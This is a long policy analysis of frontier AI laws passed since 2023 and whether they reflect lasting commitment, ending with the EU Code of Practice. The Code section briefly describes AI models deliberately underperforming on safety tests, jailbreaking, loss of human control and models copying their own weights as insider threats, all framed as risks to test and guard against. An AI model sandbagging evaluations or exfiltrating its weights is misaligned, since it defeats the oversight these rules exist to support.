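# Frontier AI laws passed since 2023: lasting political commitment or weakened transparency rules?

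## The 2023 surge of attention and the claim that it was shallow

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which policymakers call frontier models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted such laws since 2024. In 2023, political leaders began to say that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. By early 2025, several of the most important governments had largely dropped the subject, and some observers concluded that the concern had always been shallow. The new laws are the obvious evidence against that conclusion, but the strength of this evidence depends on what the laws require of developers, whether anyone enforces them and who would defend them.

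### The events of 2023

Public attention to AI surged after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Its other proposals included new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, and liability for harm. Audits and liability later reappeared in American state bills.

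In May a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

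The same three executives met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, they discussed the severity of existential risk with him and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. His government also refocused its AI taskforce on safety, appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead it, and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

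President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it told federal agencies to write guidance, plans and studies, but one section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that later appeared in state law.

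The summit opened two days later at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union declared that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is cautiously worded. Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities, but the declaration places no duty on developers.

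Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute that November to study and test models, but neither could block a release. By the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments had agreed to link such institutes in a network, and leading AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments. The G7 had also produced a voluntary code of conduct. Apart from the reporting duty in Biden's order, the surge created almost no legal obligations. European Union legislators were preparing binding rules, though, by reworking a draft AI Act, begun before ChatGPT, to cover general-purpose models.

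### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Support for regulation began to weaken while the summits were still going on. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, although it had proposed covering such models 18 months earlier. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects the reversal to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company with close ties to President Macron's party. In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House AI task force, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" in spring 2024. He thought colleagues were beginning to agree with him, according to the Politico report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

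The first large defeat came in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after heavy industry lobbying. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first bill at state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. The federal reporting duty ended next. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a regulation to put the duty on a regular footing, but President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

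Investment replaced safety, the focus at Bletchley, as the main theme of the February 2025 Paris summit, which its French hosts named the AI Action Summit. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance telling the delegates, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Within months, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety," according to Kraus.

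A change of name is weak evidence by itself, and both institutes kept testing models. The rest of the record is stronger evidence. Kraus attributes much of the shift to the Trump administration but also points to competition with China, industry pressure and the growing profits of AI companies. The French reversal came a year before Trump's election, which supports his view that other causes mattered. He notes that American states were still passing AI laws but treats them as exceptions to the trend.

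The federal government has since partly reconsidered its position. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered a government review of such models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The executive order that followed in June made the review voluntary.

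### The shallow-surge claim

According to the sceptical account of these years, the attention of 2023 came from a small elite and lacked wider support, so it faded quickly and left little behind. No single author makes the whole claim. It combines three arguments that different people have made for different purposes, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The argument about elite origin is the best documented. In October 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation each had such a fellow on staff (Lazzaro, 2023, *The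 truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Critics feared that talk of long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would constrain companies sooner.

People sympathetic to the cause describe its methods in much the same way. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says advocates played an "inside game" from jobs in laboratories, government and think tanks. Something similar happened in Sweden, where *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion pieces in leading newspapers, found that academics rather than politicians led the debate.

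All this shows whom government officials listened to in 2023. It is poor evidence of how long the resulting policies would last, because specialists are often the first to press for rules on a new technology. The Politico investigation is also about Washington, but the binding rules came from elsewhere.

At first, the polls seem to contradict the claim that support was narrow. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. About 40% agreed in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates that used the same wording. Another 2023 YouGov poll, cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), found that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

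Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, accepts that safety rules poll well but thinks this matters little. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit, he points out that AI safety does not appear when pollsters ask people which issues they care about most. Neither American party had made the cause its own, so politicians could ignore it without political consequences. He traces this to advocates' early choice to be an "elite movement" with little to offer the general public. On his account, many people supported safety rules but few felt strongly about them. This is a better argument than the claim that only a few people were worried, and it is consistent with the 70% figure, because respondents can agree with a statement without giving anything up.

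As early as May 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024) that the movement "probably peaked in March 2023", with the pause letter. He cited Schumer's plans for federal AI policy, which leaned towards funding research and staying ahead of China. Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* blames the alarm of 2023 for the reaction against it. By December 2024, Leicht had concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the burst of activity "has failed to set up sufficiently binding and lasting measures so far".

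Leicht's two essays together come closest to making the full claim, but even he does not say that 2023 left nothing. He counts the safety institutes as a real success and thinks advocates should have put more of their effort there. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is much more hopeful about the same institutes, and treats the path from expert alarm in 2023 to new public bodies by 2025 as a sign that fear of losing control of AI now drives state policy. The institutes are limited evidence for that conclusion, because the British and American governments were renaming theirs in 2025, and the American one was given a new brief to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

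Cowen and Leicht wrote before any American state had enacted a frontier AI law. Cowen expected the rush of state bills to end in a single, fairly permissive federal approach. Leicht warned advocates against using up their credibility on state bills, because he doubted that even comprehensive laws outside the main centres of power could change what the big developers did. The laws that states later passed are therefore a fair test of the third part of the claim, that the surge left little behind. They are weaker evidence on the other two parts, since the number of people behind a cause doesn't determine whether it wins a lasting law.

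### What makes a rule binding

A rule is fully binding when it creates a legal duty, a public body can enforce that duty, and a breach carries a penalty. The Bletchley Declaration has none of these features. The Seoul commitments contain promises by companies, but no regulator can punish a company that breaks them. Biden's order did create a duty under the Defense Production Act, an older statute on national defence, and put a department in charge of it. But the next president could cancel the order with a signature, whereas a legislature has to vote to repeal a statute.

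Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can displace, or preempt, state law on the same subject. State AI laws have faced that threat from the start.

A rule can be legally binding without demanding much. The new laws mainly require developers to write and publish a safety framework, which explains how they identify, test for and reduce severe risks from their models. CSIS found this requirement in all nine of the state bills, international instruments and industry proposals it compared. Leading developers were already publishing much of this material voluntarily, often as "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies, though Phillips-Robins and Singer note that practice varied between companies and no law required it. A law of this kind makes publication mandatory but may let developers decide much of the content.

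Because capability is hard to measure, legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models their laws cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the number in Biden's order. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, poses "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable models. Developers can estimate compute before a model exists, but it is only a proxy for capability. When SB 1047 used the 10^26 threshold, together with a training cost of $100 million, critics objected that a fixed number would eventually cover routine models and miss smaller ones that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, those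 with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Four laws now impose such duties. Three are state statutes specifically about frontier models. The fourth, the EU AI Act, is much broader, and the duties for general-purpose models are one part of it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents it as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI, with rules on uses ranging from social scoring to software that sorts job applications.

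| Law | Jurisdiction | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | European Union | Entry into force: August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models: from August 2025. Commission's enforcement powers over those models: from 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | California | Signature: September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, Responsible AI Safety and Education Act | New York | Signature: December 2025. Amendment: March 2026. Effective date: January 2027 |
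| SB 315 | Illinois | Signature: July 2026 |

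## Four readings of the laws

Most people who have studied the four laws roughly agree on what they contain but interpret them differently. Some see proof that the concern of 2023 became a lasting commitment. Others see the laws as weakened versions of stronger bills, as the planned first stage of a longer effort, or as having little to do with 2023. Few authors hold any of these readings without qualification, and several provide evidence for more than one. The readings can also overlap, because a legislature may accept a weak law under pressure and still intend to strengthen it.

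### The laws as lasting commitment

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the four laws create duties, name an authority to enforce them and set penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes California's law in its briefing *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) but concedes that the state now holds developers legally accountable to their own commitments.

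The timing of the three state laws strengthens the case, because governors signed all of them after President Trump had returned to office. If legislators had only been following a trend, they would probably have stopped when the federal government began opposing state regulation of frontier AI. Despite that opposition, CSIS finds "signs of an emerging consensus" that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

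The states also copied one another. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recounts in *The new frontier* that New York and California at first disagreed over definitions, obligations and penalties. Within months New York amended its law to align with California's, which IAPP calls a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois followed. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Joseph Dunne of George Washington University writes that the three statutes look like "an intentionally coordinated set". The free-market think tank R Street, which opposes this spread, titled its critique *AI Policy Contagion*.

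Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that SB 53 works as a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. The state's consumer privacy law had the same effect. The law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reaches the same conclusion about the three laws together. On the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three.

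Most of this evidence shows how far the rules have spread, though, and rules can spread because they are easy to adopt. New York's case is evidence against treating copying as a sign of strength. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. New York then moved towards California's approach, which has no such bar. Large majorities can be misleading too. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that the California Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. But that vote came before the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, proposed adding stronger transparency duties for frontier companies that July.

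### The laws as what remained after the cuts

Critics of the laws start with the bills that failed. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills had failed to win enough support, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. It calls the measures with the widest support the "minimum common denominator". This finding is more useful to the critics than a campaigner's complaint would be, because the CSIS comparison does not set out to belittle the laws.

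SB 53 replaced a stronger bill, and legislators weakened SB 53 further before it passed. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that, among other changes, they cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped third-party auditing. Governor Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this remark in criticizing the bill.

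The critics' deeper objection is that the law lets companies set their own standards. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis published after the signing describes SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies "can fill in as they establish best practices". Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the law gives the state "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Felix Moses states the main complaint in his survey of the state's rules, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026): "Nothing sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release." A company could therefore publish and follow a framework that tolerates a great deal of risk without breaking any rule about how safe its model must be.

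Illinois added annual audits, but they do not fully answer this objection. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the auditors check whether companies comply "with their own standards". If that description is right, an auditor can fault a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a lax one.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) places SB 53 in a history that includes nuclear regulation, with its inspections, safety committees, reporting structures and quality-assurance programmes. This older law on dangerous technology shows what a stricter approach might look like, and a duty to publish a document is a small demand by comparison.

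One fact against the most dismissive version of this reading is that industry practice was uneven. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber-terrorism. A duty to assess such risks and publish the method therefore requires little change from the companies that already do so and more from the others, though critics can fairly say that industry practice is a poor model for a law.

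The other concerns the use of SB 1047 as the yardstick. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, created new liability for harm and required cloud providers to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time, so a law that requires less than SB 1047 may still require a lot.

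### Transparency as a first stage

People who hold this reading accept that the laws are modest and think they should be for now. Their main source is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), whose lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of Carnegie and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to prepare the report when he vetoed SB 1047. It describes its approach as "trust but verify" and neither supports nor opposes any particular bill.

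The argument starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an assessment by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. If governments act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The dilemma applies less to scams, biased outputs and breaches of privacy, which are well documented, than to AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. For those risks, the evidence in mid-2025 was growing but unclear, and experts who looked at the same findings placed societal-scale harm anywhere from months to decades away.

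Bommasani and colleagues propose to escape the dilemma with rules that generate evidence: public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, access for independent researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. Such rules would burden developers little if the dangers prove small, and if they prove large, the government would learn of them sooner and have grounds for stricter measures. The proposal is also a reply to the objection, recorded in the Assembly committee's analysis, that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation.

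Under "trust but verify," the authors argue that governments should trust developers to design their safety practices because developers hold most of the technical knowledge, but should verify the results because companies have misled the public before. They cite the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and the oil industry, which had internal evidence about climate change, though they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives. They favor acting early because the first technical choices of the internet's designers persisted after risks emerged. They also think policymakers need not wait for a disaster, since people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

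By late 2026, some of the missing evidence had arrived. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that once-hypothetical risks have become serious, documented concerns. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to databases. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It argues that California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

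John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments may run out of time if they wait for the uncertainty to clear, because building the capacity to govern well takes so long. A disclosure law can therefore be worth passing for the staff and expertise it forces a state to acquire, even if officials learn little from the first documents.

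These authors make the best case for the laws as written, but some of them are defending their own design. Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and *Trust but Verify*. Cuéllar co-led the California Report, helped write *Trust but Verify*, and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates. Bailey's agreement is useful partly because he comes from outside this group.

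SB 53 as passed also falls short of the plan. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong independent checks on companies' claims, but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Anyone can call a weak law a first stage, but that description is accurate only if further stages follow once the evidence arrives.

California has taken some steps in that direction. Moses describes two further state laws, one creating a voluntary class of accredited auditors and another setting up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and "kill switches" for shutting models down. A shutdown requirement was one of the most disputed parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. His order fits the first-stage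 reading better than anything in SB 53, although it puts no new duty on developers.

### The laws as products of other causes

The remaining possibility is that the laws would have passed even if the events of 2023 had left no commitment. No author argues this at length. The case for it combines several partial explanations, some of which fit the facts better than others.

One reading is that the companies wanted the laws. According to Crowell, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said that the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework". A company that expects regulation has good reason to prefer one mild standard to many different ones. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) gives a more cynical version, citing Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that a company as large as Facebook could bear new rules more easily than a small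 competitor. This cynical version fits the state laws badly, because their heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers and a small rival escapes most of the burden.

Another possible explanation is the arrival of alarming new models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in American AI policy debate to the announcement of Mythos in April 2026, well after the 2023 surge. But California, New York and the European Union had all legislated before anyone outside Anthropic had reason to fear Mythos. Of the four laws, only the Illinois one came late enough that the model could have influenced its adoption.

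Legislators may also have had other aims. R Street reports that some states are pairing frontier rules with child-safety measures, partly to get around President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In such a package, the rules on catastrophic risk could pass because voters are worried about their children.

CSIS attributes the similarity of the frameworks to "coevolution", which links the laws back to 2023. Between late 2023 and 2025, many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups worked on all of them, and some of the groups had the same funders. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Bommasani helped to write both the code and the California Report. The states' compute threshold also goes back to Biden's order. It seems clear, then, that much of the laws' text came from the surge of 2023. That doesn't establish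 that the surge also explains why legislators voted for them, because a legislature can adopt an existing proposal for reasons its authors never had.

### How much a law can prove

Choosing between these readings requires a rule for what counts as evidence of commitment. Commitment is a government's willingness to keep constraining developers even when that means, for example, losing investment or the goodwill of a powerful industry, or fighting with Washington. Nobody can observe this willingness directly. A law is evidence of it only to the extent that a government with shallow commitment would have been less likely to pass the law.

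Probability theory expresses this rule with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a law would pass if commitment were deep divided by the chance that it would pass if commitment were shallow. Multiplying the prior odds of deep commitment by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the ratio is 1, the law's passage is not evidence for either view.

Suppose that an observer starts undecided, at 50%. The figures below are illustrative and do not estimate anything about the real laws.

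| Event | Chance if commitment is deep | Chance if commitment is shallow | Likelihood ratio | Belief in deep commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap disclosure law that companies welcome is passed | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A costly law is passed and survives opposition | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| A costly law is proposed and fails | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |

Passing a politically easy law barely changes the observer's belief that a government is committed, because a half-hearted government would often pass it too, to please worried voters without angering anyone. Passing a politically difficult law is much stronger evidence, because a half-hearted government would almost never manage it. If a difficult law fails, the observer's belief falls, but by much less than it would have risen if the law had passed, because even committed governments often lose such fights. If a state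 rejects a difficult law and then passes an easy one, and the observer treats these as independent events, the two likelihood ratios nearly cancel and leave belief at 49%.

If three states independently passed laws that impose little burden, each law would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise belief from 50% to 77%. But if two of the states simply copied the first, their laws would add less, and in the extreme case nothing. The coordination that Dunne describes is therefore a reason to count the three state laws as fewer than three pieces of evidence. A state that adds a burden of its own, as Illinois did with audits, provides new evidence.

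The arithmetic also shows a weakness in the first-stage reading. Suppose a committed government would be certain to start with disclosure, so that the 90% in the table becomes 100%. The ratio rises only to 1.67, because a shallow government would still pass such a law 60% of the time. Good reasons for starting small can explain why a government hasn't passed a more demanding law, but they can't make a disclosure law strong evidence of commitment, which has to come from what the government does next.

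Other causes make a government with shallow commitment more likely to act. If a frightening new model raised the chance of such a government passing a costly law from one in twenty to one in five, and the figure for deep commitment stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 8 to 2. Belief in deep commitment would then reach 67% instead of 89%.

The real laws fall somewhere between the two examples. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 "watered-down" and reported that technology companies were still resisting it, though more quietly than they had resisted SB 1047. In Illinois, according to the NYU Stern Center, the audit rule passed despite fierce industry lobbying, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it would bind, did not join the opposition.

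Transformer also reported that Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left a post as a White House AI adviser, put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September 2025 at about 75%. For anyone who shared that estimate, the signing could raise belief in any explanation of the law by at most roughly a third, for example from 50% to 67%, and by that much only if the explanation made the signing certain. Ball made his forecast late in the process, however, so this limit applies to the final step and not to the preceding year of drafting and bargaining.

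### The questions that divide the readings

Five questions about the laws would change these probabilities, and people who hold different readings should expect different answers to them.

The laws are stronger evidence of commitment if they force developers to test, report or spend in ways they would otherwise avoid. A government with only a shallow commitment could easily have passed laws that just make developers publish what they would have published anyway. The first-stage reading holds only if officials receive information they can use to write better rules.

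A planned first stage and a retreat both produce a modest law. The provisions that legislators removed before passage, and their reasons for removing them, help to tell the two apart. Bommasani and colleagues treated third-party evaluation as a key instrument of their approach, so it is hard to explain the removal of the audit duty from SB 53 as a faithful attempt to carry out their plan. The removal of a clumsy shutdown rule would be easier to explain that way.

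Enforcement shows whether a government is still committed to a law after passing it, because enforcing it takes staff, money and a readiness to confront large companies year after year. If regulators never ask for a document or open a case, the laws begin to look symbolic. An early lack of fines proves little by itself, because a new regulator needs time to find breaches and companies may be complying.

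A law that survives opposition intact is better evidence of political commitment than one nobody has attacked. When the federal government threatens to sue a state or withhold funds, or when industry presses for delay, a legislature with little commitment has a ready reason to back down. Survival is weaker evidence when the law's opponents were deadlocked, because the law may have lasted more through their disagreement than through its defenders' commitment.

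Support and causes are the hardest to establish. If voters, unions, churches or politicians in both parties would defend the laws, the 2023 concern has gained the wider base that Leicht thought it lacked. Support that comes mainly from the regulated companies could disappear when the rules start to hurt them. A broad coalition that formed around child safety or the shock of Mythos might protect the laws for decades, but it would be little evidence of how deep the 2023 concern had been.

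## What the EU requires of the most capable models

Critics complain that the American laws require little beyond publishing a document. The EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they pose and protect them from theft. But the Act states these duties in only a few lines. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which companies are free not to sign, so the strength of the European rules depends on how the Code relates to the Act.

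### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Under the Act, a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market is a provider. Providers generally have documentation and copyright duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. *Article 51* puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

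The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training such a model then cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies developed them. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and it can do so without sending the Act back through the full legislative process. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

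The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice will often be due while the model is still in training. In the same notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and if its arguments fall short, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself.

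The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the size and quality of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
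- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

This route partly addresses the objection that a compute threshold misses smaller models with dangerous capabilities, but it works only if somebody notices the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

These rules apply regardless of a company's revenue, whereas the American state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large companies. Releasing a model as open source does not remove it from the systemic-risk category either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers explains that open-source models may be exempt from some of the basic duties, but the additional duties apply to any model with systemic risk.

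The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models on the market before that date, Article 111 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. Leading developers replace their best models within months, so by 2027 the extension will mostly cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 first requires providers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, as part of this evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's index showed that developers' testing was uneven in 2025, so even this first duty probably requires new work from some of them.

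Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The Act defines these broadly, as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duty covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, so it can apply before release. Its weakness is that Article 55 contains no number or test for how much mitigation is enough. A provider that reduces a grave risk only slightly has still mitigated it in the ordinary sense of the word.

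Providers must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The reports must include possible corrective measures. Providers must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This matters for safety because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

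Providers can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 in several ways. They may rely on an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following such a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Providers that use neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. The authorities must keep whatever they obtain under the article confidential, including trade secrets, and much of it will therefore never become public.

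### The Code of Practice as a procedure

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. Only the third, on safety and security, concerns systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

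The chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) first requires each signatory to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of approving it internally. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The company must reassess the framework at least once a year, and the review must cover any failures to follow it.

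Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full risk assessment, starting by identifying the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to privacy or democratic processes, and write scenarios showing how each risk could arise.

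The developer then analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering outside information, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimates can be numbers or labels such as "moderate". The rules for testing are stricter. Testers must try at least as hard as potential misusers would to draw out dangerous capabilities, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

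The company sets the acceptance criteria itself. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, a company might define a lower tier as finding simple flaws in small programs and an upper tier as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. It might then accept a model in the upper tier only if access is limited to vetted security firms. It would have to justify that decision and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

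If the risks do not meet the criteria, the company may not continue developing, releasing or using the model. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment until the risks are acceptable. New York's original bill would also have barred some releases, but under the Code the company that wants to release the model decides whether the ban applies.

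A company could therefore try to pass any model by setting lax criteria. The chapter makes this harder by requiring the criteria to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office would have grounds to challenge a framework that tolerated obvious dangers, whereas Illinois's auditors might not. But its challenge would depend on the meaning of "appropriate", and industry has a large influence on that meaning because the chapter defines "best practice" as whatever providers of such models accept as the best methods at the time. Many of the duties require the "state of the art", which has to go beyond best practice. If one developer invents a better test, its competitors may have to catch up, but the requirement is less useful if all of them are careless about the same risk.

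Safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaking, in which users word requests to get around a model's restrictions. The company might filter the model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or widen access in stages. For security, the company must plan for insiders and for criminal groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, but for state hackers only if it expects them. The chapter also counts AI models as possible insider threats, since a model might copy its own weights elsewhere. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, because an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

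A company must give the AI Office access to a report on its model by the time the model is released. The company has to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It must also supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let officials check whether the company has interpreted its results fairly. The Office can allow a company acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company sends an interim version at once. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

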